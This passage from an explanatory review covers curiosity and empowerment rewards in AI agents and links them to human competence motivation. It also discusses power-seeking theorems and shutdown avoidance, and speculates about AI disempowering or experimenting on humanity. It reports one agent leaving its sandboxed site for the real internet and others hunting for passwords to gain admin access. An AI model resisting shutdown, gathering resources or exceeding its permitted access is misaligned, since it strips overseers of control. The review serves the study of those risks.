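| Static on 100 pixels, no remote | 100 | 0 | 0 |
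| Working remote, random presses | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Working remote, same button every time | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Broken remote, random presses | 0 | 0 | 5 |

An agent following the occupancy principle gets as much reward from 32 dead buttons as from 32 working ones, if its designer counts the dead ones as separate actions. The principle rewards acting freely, whether or not the actions achieve anything. Raising β would make the reward depend on results, but only on how unpredictable they are. In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' building, agents with a higher β spent more time in a room where their moves had random results. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time there because they could not reliably get food.

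## Competence motivation in people compared with empowerment in agents

An agent that seeks empowerment may never use the control it gains. People usually want to use their abilities as well as have them, and they often lose interest in an ability once it stops improving. Psychologists call this competence motivation, and they described it decades before anyone defined empowerment.

### White's argument for effectance

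In the 1950s, many experimental psychologists followed Hull in tracing behaviour to bodily needs. According to *Robert Winthrop White*, by Harvard's Department of Psychology, psychoanalysts focused on sex and aggression. The American psychologist Robert White argued in *Motivation reconsidered* (1959) that neither approach explained why animals and children explore and play.

One way to save Hull's theory was to add new drives for exploring, handling objects and being active. Barto explains that White thought this would change the idea of a drive beyond recognition, because the urge to explore, unlike hunger, does not come from a shortage in the body. An animal can also find an increase in this urge rewarding, as when it seeks out something new.

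Another explanation was that animals learn to explore because exploring has led to food, sex or safety. But a learned reward loses its power if it stops predicting anything. A bell that used to signal dinner soon stops being attractive when no dinner follows, while the chance to explore stays attractive. White also rejected the idea that exploration serves to reduce anxiety, as Wikiversity's *Effectance motivation* (2021) notes. If exploration did serve that purpose, children should play most when they are afraid.

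White instead proposed effectance, a single motive to affect the environment and deal with it competently. He described it as "what the neuromuscular system wants to do when it is otherwise unoccupied". It operates when no bodily need is urgent, and the satisfaction it gives is a feeling of efficacy.

Experiments with babies support this. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to infants' feet. Infants as young as three months kicked to make the mobile move. In similar studies, babies kept operating a mobile or a set of lights even after they had stopped watching, except for a quick glance to check the result. They smiled and cooed when their own movements produced the effect, but not when it happened independently. Rovee-Collier concluded that control itself seemed to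 have become the reward.

### Competence and autonomy as needs

Self-determination theory builds on White's idea. In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) propose that people have innate psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (connection with others). They define a need as something people must have to thrive, whether or not they value it.

The need for competence is essentially White's effectance. Autonomy means acting willingly and in line with one's own values, which is different from being independent or controlling events. Competence and autonomy can occur separately, as when a skilled pianist is forced to perform or a beginner strums a guitar badly for fun.

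In experiments, praise for doing well makes people more interested in an activity, but only if they feel responsible for their success. Threats, deadlines and surveillance reduce interest, although they don't make people less skilled. Deci and Ryan report an analysis of 128 studies in which tangible rewards for an activity also reduced intrinsic motivation, a finding they acknowledge is controversial. By contrast, in the usual formula for an agent's reward, adding points for a task doesn't change the size of the bonus for novelty or empowerment, though the agent may pursue that bonus less.

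People can need competence without desiring it. Deci and Ryan say that children "do not play to feel competent". They also describe a man who becomes absorbed in playing a piece of music at a keyboard. He would not enjoy it if he were unable to play or had no choice, but his purpose is to play the music. People mostly pursue competence for its own sake when they have been short of it. Deci and Ryan regard an unusually strong desire for control as a likely sign that someone's needs have gone unmet. On their theory, an agent that put control above everything else would be a poor model of a healthy person.

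### A pianist with nothing left to learn

Suppose a pianist who has mastered one piece sits at a piano with 88 keys. If she can reliably strike any key and hear its note, her empowerment over one keystroke is log₂ 88, or 6.46 bits, even before she plays anything.

If somebody locks the 44 keys that the piece does not use, her empowerment falls by 1 bit, but she can still play the piece as well as before. Effective empowerment, which depends on what she actually does, does not measure her skill any better. If she always plays the piece exactly the same way, her choice of notes never varies, so her effective empowerment is zero.

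Practice can increase empowerment by making results more reliable. If a beginner playing fast is equally likely to hit the intended key or the one above it, empowerment is only about 5.5 bits. But once every keystroke is reliable, a one-keystroke measure cannot increase further, no matter how many difficult pieces the pianist learns. A measure with a longer horizon could still increase, since a hard passage requires many precise movements in a row. Even then, playing music would count no more than playing any other sequence of notes.

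People also tend to prefer tasks that are neither too easy nor hopeless. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* cites evidence that children choose harder games when they are playing for fun. *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow* (Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman, 2022) offers a measure that can explain this preference. It proposes that flow, the state of being absorbed in what one is doing, depends on the mutual information between the means someone uses and the ends they want. In five experiments covering several activities, raising this mutual information increased flow.

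For example, suppose a player wins a round if she hits a target and loses if she misses. If she hits it half the time, knowing whether she hit it gives 1 bit of information about whether she won. If she hits it 99 times in 100, it gives only 0.08 bits, because she was almost certain to win anyway. But her empowerment over the result rises from 0.32 bits to 0.96 bits, assuming she can always miss on purpose. Getting better therefore makes her, like the pianist who has mastered a piece, more empowered but, on this measure, less absorbed.

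Empowerment doesn't depend on effort. A mechanical piano with buttons for 128 different recordings would give its owner 7 bits of empowerment, more than a pianist gets from choosing a single key, but pressing the buttons takes no musical skill. People may not value effort itself either, since a good pianist can enjoy playing something easily. The experiments on praise suggest that people care more about being responsible for the result than about effort.

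An agent's estimate of its own empowerment is a partial counterpart of the feeling of efficacy. It can be too high or too low, like a person's confidence, and it can influence where the agent goes, but nothing in the formula requires the agent to feel it.

### Whether people seek empowerment

The largest study of empowerment in people used *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and can eventually make 720 elements. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players. They were unpaid and tried 158 combinations on average.

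They scored each element by how many different elements it could produce in combination with others. *Human* can produce 83 and *alien* only one. This score is a count rather than mutual information, but the two rise together in a game without randomness.

Players could not know these counts, so Brändle and colleagues used neural networks to estimate what a player might expect. The networks learned from the meanings of the elements' names and from part of the game's rules, then predicted which of the remaining combinations would work and what they would make. The researchers compared each choice with a random combination the player could have tried instead. In the table, a larger coefficient means a score predicted choices more strongly, and zero means it did not help predict them.

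| Analysis | Score | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Empowerment | 0.38 |
| Main comparison | Uncertainty (favours elements the player has seldom used) | 0.22 |
| With recency added | Recency (favours elements the player has just used) | 1.76 |
| With recency added | Empowerment | 0.40 |
| Choice and alternative both succeed or both fail | Empowerment | 0.08 |
| With predicted success as a rival | Empowerment | 0.12 |

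Recency was the strongest influence, partly because the game leaves elements on the workspace after a failed attempt. Brändle and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of uncertainty from random choice. The last two rows matter more for empowerment. A failed combination produces nothing to build on, so a high empowerment score partly reflects a high chance of success. The comparison is rough because the researchers calculated the scores differently in these analyses, but much of the original effect may come from people trying combinations they expect to work.

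The players' decisions to stop are better evidence. Players were more likely to continue after making elements with many uses (coefficient 0.41). They were less likely to continue after recent successes (−0.31), perhaps because people like to stop after doing well.

Brändle and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the game with 97 people, and gave another 98 a version with the same rules but scrambled pictures and nonsense names. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in the normal version and −0.05 in the scrambled one. People evidently had to know what the elements were to seek useful ones.

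It is still unclear whether players wanted options for their own sake. A player who only wants a large collection also has a good reason to make *human* early, because it leads to 83 more elements. In the two smaller games, players also earned 10 cents for each new element. A better test would be to tell players that their next combination is their last and let them choose between making *human* and making *alien*. A player who only wants a large collection should have no preference, while one who values options for their own sake should still prefer *human*.

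*Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, a later study, found that children playing a version of the game relied less on empowerment and more on uncertainty than adults did, and that the gap narrowed with age. A follow-up experiment indicated that the children differed in their strategy rather than in their ideas about what the elements could do. However, Yiu and colleagues cite earlier work of their own in which empowerment described children's exploration well.

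Yiu and colleagues tested preferences more directly with three imaginary machines for making stars. One produced the same size of star whichever slot a person used. Another produced stars of random sizes. The third had large, medium and small slots, each of which made a star of the matching size. Only the third machine gives its user any empowerment over the star's size, and it gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

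The researchers asked 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults which machine they would keep. For making new things at work, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the third machine, which was the controllable one. For play, 59% of adults still chose it, but only 31% of children did, about what random choice would produce. The children's preference for control was weakest in play, where White's theory would lead us to expect it to be strongest. Children may find a machine with unpredictable results more fun, or they may soon exhaust what they can do with three sizes of star, so that even the controllable machine offers little to master.

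### Learning what can be controlled

People can gain control by finding out how something works, without moving anywhere or making anything. Yiu and colleagues point out that research on empowerment, including the study of *Little Alchemy 2*, usually treats empowerment as a feature of situations rather than something gained through understanding. Mantiuk and colleagues studied what happens when an agent's understanding changes as it explores. In their simpler experiment, the agent seeking empowerment avoided the lava by staying where it started. They also tested Dreamer, an agent that has to learn from images both how to describe its situation and what its actions do.

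With empowerment as its reward, Dreamer explored all of the corner room where it started but never got through the narrow exit. The researchers then trained it with only intrinsic rewards in four kinds of grid world, which were either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. Afterwards they tested it in new layouts with only extrinsic rewards.

Novelty and information gain prepared agents better for predictable worlds, while empowerment prepared them better for random ones. In a predictable world, the empowerment agent settled in what Mantiuk and colleagues call a "comfort zone", far from obstacles. Where walls or balls moved at random, no spot stayed safe, so it had to keep moving to preserve its options. The agent seeking information gain became stuck on the randomly moving walls. The novelty agent's descriptions of familiar places kept changing slightly, so it could find novelty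 without going anywhere new. Combining information gain with empowerment generally worked as well as either reward alone, or better.

Mantiuk and colleagues compare this with a child learning to walk. Walking gives the child new places to be curious about, and that curiosity encourages more walking. The results support the idea that curiosity and control can reinforce each other, but the experiments used only simulated agents in small grids. The comfort zone also clearly differs from effectance, since a child who is safe and free to move around usually starts playing.

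### Rewarding progress towards goals

Barto draws on White to describe competence as a broad set of reusable skills. A pianist who can read music and play scales, for example, does not have to learn each new piece note by note. Barto contrasts this with Schmidhuber's emphasis on better predictions. A pianist may be able to predict exactly how a wrong note will sound and still be unable to avoid playing it.

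Oudeyer and colleagues have developed a measure that fits this idea more closely, called competence progress. A robot sets itself a goal, such as moving a ball to a particular spot, and records how close it gets. It then favours the kinds of goal at which it has been improving fastest. If $C(g)$ is the agent's success rate at goal $g$, a simple reward of this kind is

$$r_{\text{int}} = C_{\text{after}}(g) - C_{\text{before}}(g)$$

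For the pianist, success could mean playing a piece without a mistake:

| Situation | Success rate before and after practice | Competence progress | Empowerment over one keystroke (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered piece | 100%, 100% | 0 | 6.46 |
| Mastered piece, unused keys locked | 100%, 100% | 0 | 5.46 |
| Challenging piece | 40%, 60% | 0.2 | 6.46 |
| Hopelessly difficult piece | 0%, 0% | 0 | 6.46 |

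A reward for competence progress favours the challenging piece without a separate rule about difficulty. It also gives the agent a reason to use its abilities, since it has to attempt a goal to find out whether it has improved. While practising, the agent can have reaching the goal as its immediate aim, much as the man at the keyboard is trying to play the music.

However, this reward for growth gives no credit for using a skill that is already perfect. An agent with no other reward would abandon every piece as soon as it had mastered it, but people enjoy playing pieces they know well. *The need for competence* (Progress Focused, 2025) describes research that divides the need for competence into several parts, including performing a task well and growing in ability, and matches each to a different reinforcement learning model.

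When skills can fade, taking the absolute value of the change in success rate, as Chartouny and colleagues recommend for learning progress, would be a sensible way to choose what to practise but a risky reward. An agent whose success rate fell from 60% to 40% and then recovered would earn 0.2 for the drop and another 0.2 for the recovery, so it could collect reward by repeatedly losing and regaining the same skill. If the reward were the signed change instead, the drop and the recovery would cancel out.

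An agent's reward would resemble a human motive for competence only if the agent set itself goals that it could meet more or less well, and valued both meeting them and improving. The agent would also have to distinguish its own success from luck or help. If a ball reaches the target 70% of the time without the agent and 90% of the time with it, the agent should get credit for only the difference of 20 percentage points. The skills would also have to be useful for further goals, since the agent could otherwise keep improving at useless ones, such as standing still in slightly different ways.

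Such an agent would still choose its goals by a formula that a designer gave it, which falls well short of autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense. It might also have no feeling of efficacy. That would be a serious difference from people, but perhaps not a decisive one, because the man at the keyboard is not playing to feel effective. An agent that kept taking on difficult tasks and learning to do them would have much more of White's motive than one that only kept its options open.

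## Whether rewards for curiosity and control lead to power-seeking

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve many different goals, and keeping options open is a mild form of it. An empowerment reward might teach an agent to want control for its own sake. Or the agent might want something else and seek control as a means to it, much as people with very different plans all have a reason to earn money.

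The second possibility worries many AI researchers because it does not depend on anyone rewarding control. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warns that an AI "may derive subgoals" that make it want to get rid of people. He reasons that current systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal someone gives them, not with human well-being.

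Wanting control for its own sake and wanting it as a means lead to different behaviour when an agent has to give up control to get something. Suppose a one-way door leads from a junction to a small room with a prize in it. An agent that wants the prize, and values control only as a means, will go through the door, while an agent that wants only control will stay at the junction. People could satisfy the first agent by giving it the prize, but the second only by giving it more control. That may reduce someone else's control, since Yang and colleagues found that an assistant trained to help one person often reduced a bystander's empowerment.

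### Why most goals favour staying switched on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about control as a means to other goals. A three-state example illustrates it. An agent can be in a red room, in a blue room or switched off. From either room it can stay, go to the other room or switch itself off permanently. One state gives a reward of 2 per step, another 1 and the third 0. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so its best policy is to go to the state worth 2 and stay there.

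There are six ways to assign the three rewards. Being off is worth 2 in two of them, so the agent should switch itself off in those two cases and stay on in the other four. With 99 rooms, switching off would be best in only one case in 100.

The general proof relies on swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes switching off the best choice, exchanging the reward for being off with the reward for the red room makes staying on best. Every assignment that favours switching off therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on, so switching off cannot be best in more than half of all assignments.

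This works only if the environment has a certain symmetry. The long-run outcomes available to an agent that stays on must include a copy of those available to an agent that switches off. In the example, an agent that is off can only stay in the same state forever, and an agent that is on can do the same in any room. Turner and colleagues show that many environments meet the condition when shutdown is a single inescapable state and the agent maximizes average reward. They also prove a version for agents that discount later reward, but it needs a stricter symmetry.

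They define an agent's power in a state as the reward it could expect from then on if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions and adjusted for discounting. If the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, being off has a power of 0.5, the average of one such number. Each room has a power of 0.75, the average of the largest of three such numbers. Empowerment gives the same ranking here, with log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for a room and zero for being off. But an agent with an empowerment reward should stay on in all six cases, because its reward doesn't depend on what the states are worth.

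An appendix to Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a stronger theorem that raises the guaranteed share from half to three-quarters for a slightly larger environment. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that dying immediately would be best for Pac-Man under perhaps only one reward function in a million, but that figure is a guess.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

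These theorems describe optimal policies, which trained agents rarely find. The 2019 results also assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli extend the conclusion to many other decision-making methods, including some that involve learning, as long as they are retargetable, meaning roughly that changing the target, such as which outcome earns a reward, would redirect the behaviour.

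Rewards also differ from goals. Another version of the 2019 paper explicitly assumes that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. An agent whose policy is a set of habits may have no goal that shutdown would prevent it from achieving.

A further difficulty is that "most" refers to a count of possible reward functions, and designers do not pick one at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares this with a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options means that many more rearrangements of the person's values would favour a crime, but it does not make the person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

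Thorstad also imagines giving an agent access to Dreamland, a huge network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either this would work, and the danger is easy to remove, or a sophisticated agent would realize that the states are much alike, in which case their number was never a good guide to its behaviour. This is a good objection to relying on the count, but it gives less reason to think that a particular agent would accept shutdown, since an agent with an unfinished task has a reason to stay out of Dreamland however many states it contains.

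Even a strong tendency to stay on would not show that agents will take power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense when they value the future almost as much as the present, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking power would disempower others. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. No theorem shows what the worst fears require, which is that AI systems will want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they will permanently disempower humanity.

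### Curious agents that avoid dying

The theorems do not directly cover curiosity rewards. They assume each state has a fixed reward, while a curiosity reward for the same state changes with the agent's memory or world model. But if we know how an agent calculates its reward, we can examine what it favours without counting all the alternative rewards.

Burda and colleagues observed that agents trained only on prediction error learned to avoid dying in games. If an agent's reward stops when a game ends, any positive reward per step will encourage it to survive, and in *Breakout* a constant reward for being alive is enough to produce a high score. To rule out this trivial explanation, they removed the signal that a game had ended. The agent's expected rewards then continued into the next game, so death was a transition like any other.

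The agents still avoided dying, because it took them back to the start, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In *Breakout*, losing the last life replaces a complicated pattern of remaining bricks with the familiar full wall.

This observation is better evidence than the theorems in that it comes from trained agents. However, Burda and colleagues report no experiment that varied what happened after death. If their explanation is right, the agents were avoiding familiar situations, and a game that began each new life in an unfamiliar level could teach the same kind of agent to die on purpose.

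Dying in a game also differs from being shut down, because the agent keeps playing and learning after it dies. An agent that has never experienced a permanent shutdown can't have learned a habit of avoiding one. It might still try to avoid shutdown if it could plan ahead and predict that it would get no curiosity reward once it was off.

### What else would help a curious agent

We can work out from the reward formulas which other things would be useful to an agent that plans. The results in the table are conjectures about capable agents, and nobody has shown that current curious agents pursue all of them.

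| Resource | Prediction-error reward | Learning-progress reward | Empowerment reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued operation | Useful | Useful while there is more to learn | Useful |
| More sensors | Useful, even if they pick up only noise | Useful if they show something learnable | Useful if they show effects of the agent's actions |
| More computing power | May reduce the reward by improving predictions | Useful for learning more | Useful if it makes new actions possible |
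| Access to new places or computer systems | Useful if they are hard to predict | Useful if they are learnable | Useful if the agent can affect them |
| Freedom to experiment | Useful if results are unpredictable | Useful | Useful, because a ban removes actions |

The rewards differ most clearly in whether they give an agent a reason to seek computing power. An agent rewarded for learning has such a reason, because more computing power could help it build a better world model. A better model could reduce the reward of an agent rewarded for prediction error, which might do better to keep a poor model and watch a television showing unpredictable images.

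Restricting an agent's experiments can reduce how much it learns. If the agent that tests lamp switches is forbidden to press two at once, it can expect to gain only 0.81 bits of information from its first test instead of 1. A scientific agent could lose much more information under other restrictions, such as a ban on experimenting on people. Whether it would try to get around them depends on what else it values.

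### Whether a curious AI would spare people

Some people instead expect curiosity to make AI safer. Elon Musk argued this in July 2023, in a live audio discussion about his new company, xAI. He planned to make its models "maximally curious" and expected such an AI to be "pro-humanity" (Fortune, 2023). An earlier Fortune article quotes his reason, which was that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought people were more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system taken together.

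Schmidhuber, who built some of the first curious agents, had said something similar in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). In that interview, he predicted that AIs would be smarter than people within a few decades and connected their interest in us with artificial curiosity. But in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicted that AIs would have many different goals, often at least partly in conflict with ours.

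Musk defended the idea at greater length in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel objected that an AI might turn the matter on Earth into something more interesting than people. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would only minusculely increase the number of robots, and the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. This is his best argument, because an AI with wide interests might well keep something unique if doing so required almost no sacrifice. But he also said that people would not control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are, and that his predictions were "only probabilities". So even if he is right, people might survive without much power.

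An agent can also be curious about something without caring about its welfare. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually ends badly for the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group, or dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest because that takes fewer resources. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

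Interest can also run out, as in Astral Codex Ten's example of researchers who built colonies of contented rats, learned what happened, and went back to less pleasant experiments. An AI rewarded for learning progress would stay interested in people only while it was still learning about them. That might be a long time, since human societies keep changing, but something else could still offer more to learn.

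Whether an agent finds people interesting depends on its reward formula. An agent that seeks surprisal could get more reward from a large enough screen of static than from any crowd. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about an agent that seeks complexity, because random noise can be more complex than people. An agent that seeks empowerment would value people according to how much it could affect them. It might prefer people who are easy to influence, as with the pushable boxes in Klyubin and colleagues' grid.

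Giving an AI the intended kind of curiosity may also be difficult. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that explores jungles and distant moons during training, as its designers hoped, but really wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might empty the solar system to be sure of the answer. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a forum post, distinguishes valuing truth for its own sake, as a child who loves dinosaurs may, from valuing it because it helps with something else. An AI that values truth only as a means has no reason to keep studying people once it has learned what it needs. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the same supplement, calls the hope that a superintelligence would care about people in this way badly misplaced.

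Neither side has experiments on AI systems with the abilities they are discussing. The objections still seriously weaken Musk's argument, because it depends on a curious AI preferring to leave people alive and free over anything else it could do with them, and the fact that people are more interesting than rocks does not establish that.

### What would limit the danger

How strongly a curious agent would resist shutdown depends partly on design choices. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point by switching itself off for good. If it stays on, it earns a curiosity reward of 0.1 now and at every later step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a number called the discount, and the agent chooses the option with the higher value.

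| Design | Discount | Value of staying on | Switches off for 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, weight of 1 | 0.99 | 10 | No |
| Short horizon | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Weight of 0.05 on curiosity | 0.99 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Reward fades by 10% per step | 0.99 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Reward stops for good after three steps | 0.99 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Reward stops after three steps but returns every ten | 0.99 | 3.1 | No |

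A short horizon is the most direct protection, but it also prevents the agent from pursuing useful long-term projects. A small weight on curiosity has less of a downside. When Burda and colleagues added a curiosity reward to game points with a weight of only 0.01, it improved scores in four of the five games they tried. However, a small weight protects people only if the agent is rewarded for switching off. Otherwise, any curiosity reward favours staying on. Even with a weight of 0.05, staying on is worth 5 points if the discount is 0.999.

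A bonus based on visit counts, which fades as places become familiar, has a similar weakness. It reduces the value of staying where the agent is, but it also gives the agent a reason to seek access to new places. The risk of power-seeking fades only if the agent runs out of new places it could reach.

A satiable reward would limit how much an agent wants at any one time. An agent that wants three new rooms an hour would have no reason to break into a fourth in the same hour. But as the last row of the table shows, it could still have a reason to stay switched on for the next hour. It might also secure a supply of rooms in advance, as someone who has just eaten may still fill the freezer. The safest design in the table is therefore one in which the need never returns, and this would be more like a single task than an appetite.

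### Measuring the control of language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure how much control some AI systems have in practice. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied programs in which a language model reads a description of its situation and chooses actions, such as clicking a link or typing. They estimated these agents' effective empowerment, which depends on what the agents actually do.

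Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, turns text into lists of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation end up close together. It then scores how well a later observation fits the current observation and action, and how well it fits the current observation alone. The average difference between these scores estimates how much the action reveals about the future. In two puzzles where they could calculate the true values, the estimates ranked situations in nearly the same order as those values.

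On three of four simulated websites, agents with more effective empowerment also tended to earn more reward for their tasks. On the fourth, a shopping site, the two were not clearly related, perhaps because the agents could navigate the site but had trouble reasoning about prices.

In another experiment, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could work as a shop administrator. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative value comes from the approximation. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. Song and colleagues suggest that such estimates could help people notice when an agent gains access to a restricted system,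 without listing every dangerous action in advance.

The measure can also count trivial control as useful control. One Qwen model left the simulated Reddit site for the real internet in 40% of its runs, which raised its score even though it was failing its tasks. In a customer-service test where all the models did very badly, smaller models invented invalid commands and got a variety of error messages, which counted as control, just as changing the pictures on a television would. The measure also leaves out an agent's influence on what other people or AI systems believe and decide, which could be one of the most important kinds of power.

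None of this shows that language models want control. The agent in the login experiment needed to log in to do its task, so it had an obvious reason to look for the password. Researchers could get better evidence by giving an agent a task that needs no special access, leaving a password where it could find it, and seeing whether it logged in anyway. Even then, they would have to rule out that the agent mistakenly believed the password might help with the task.

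## Making human empowerment an AI system's objective

An agent with an empowerment reward tries to keep control for itself. The same formula can reward an AI assistant for increasing the control of the person it serves, if it uses that person's actions and observations instead of the assistant's. The assistant would then only have to work out which of its own actions leave the person able to do more, without guessing what the person wants.

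### From robot laws to assistants

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) suggested replacing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves, with the aim of maintaining human empowerment. A robot cannot follow Asimov's laws unless it understands words like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. But injury and death both reduce what a person can do, so a robot that maintains someone's empowerment has a reason to keep them safe even if it doesn't understand the word. Salge and Polani offer this as a rule of thumb to accompany a robot's main job, not as a complete ethics.

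Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned the idea into a reward for an assistant that learns:

$$r = r_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The original reward covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the person's empowerment, and $c$ is the weight given to it. If heavy boxes block a corridor, a robot could carry the person past them or clear a path. The empowerment term gives a higher reward for clearing the path, which leaves the person free to choose where to go.

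They tested this on a grid where blocks hemmed in a simulated person on all four sides. Some assistants tried to infer the person's goal from their moves, while another maximized empowerment. The table gives the results of 100 trials, counting steps only when the person reached the goal:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
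| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues. An assistant that maximized empowerment was slower but never failed, so this approach seems most useful when nobody can list the likely goals in advance. In a second test, real people steered a simulated lunar lander. An assistant with a rough substitute for the empowerment reward learned to steady the craft, which helped them land it.

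Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) justified the approach mathematically in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They proved that, over a long enough horizon, the assistant's empowerment objective is a lower bound on a squared measure of the reward the person can expect. The proof assumes that every possible set of wants is equally likely.

That assumption can determine which action is better. Suppose an assistant can unlock either the kitchen or both the boiler room and the broom cupboard. If the person is equally likely to want each room, unlocking two rooms is better. If they want the kitchen nine times in ten, unlocking the kitchen is much better, but an assistant that only counts rooms will still unlock the other two.

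### A coding assistant that stops at the decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often propose a long block of code with one wrong assumption in it, and the programmer who accepts the block then has to repair it. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the obvious parts and stop where the programmer had a real choice to make.

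Their method, called Empower, needs only finished programs, without ratings from anyone. It cuts a program off at a random point and asks a language model how likely each possible length of continuation is, given the text so far. It then trains the assistant to produce the longest continuation that is still likely enough:

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta \,\}$$

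Tokens are short pieces of text, $\hat{\pi}$ is the language model's probability, and η is a threshold. With η at 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above about 0.8. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5. The first three have a combined probability of 0.92 and the fourth lowers it to 0.46, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

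Predictability is linked to empowerment because a highly predictable action carries almost no information about the future. The entropy of the programmer's next token limits how much that token can reveal about the rest of the program, but the token may reveal much less. A variable's name may be hard to predict even though it makes no difference to anything, and a predictable default setting may leave a program open to attack. Empower would leave the name to the programmer and fill in the setting.

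Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 554 programming problems, with a large language model acting as the programmer. They report an average gain in success of 192% over a baseline fine-tuned to write the next 20 tokens, regardless of what they were. However, their detailed results show a gain of about that size for only one pair of models.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Solved with Empower | Solved with 20-token baseline | Gain | Solved with best baseline |
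|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 191% | 17.0% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 31% | 19.8% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 72% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 151% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 107% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 93% | 10.1% |

The gains average about 98% with the Llama programmer and 117% with the Gemma one. Empower beat every baseline in every pairing, although its lead over the best baseline ranged from 10% to 151%.

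In a double-blind study, 18 people worked on a short Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was Llama 8B trained with Empower, using a looser threshold of 4, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens at a time. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with the other's 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted.

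People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less, but the study does not show that they liked it because it left the important decisions to them. Only one of the two assistants was trained on solutions to programming problems. The comparison would have been fairer if the rival had the same training and made equally short suggestions.

### When helping one person disempowers another

Each of these assistants serves one person with nobody else around. Yang and colleagues added a bystander to a five-by-five grid where an assistant moves boxes to help a user reach a series of goals. They count the bystander as disempowered if it has less empowerment over a whole run than it would with an assistant that acts at random. They prove that this happens when the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough, and the bystander loses more from this than it gains from the assistant's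 other actions.

They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of abilities, and trained assistants either to maximize the user's empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes empowerment | Helps with inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
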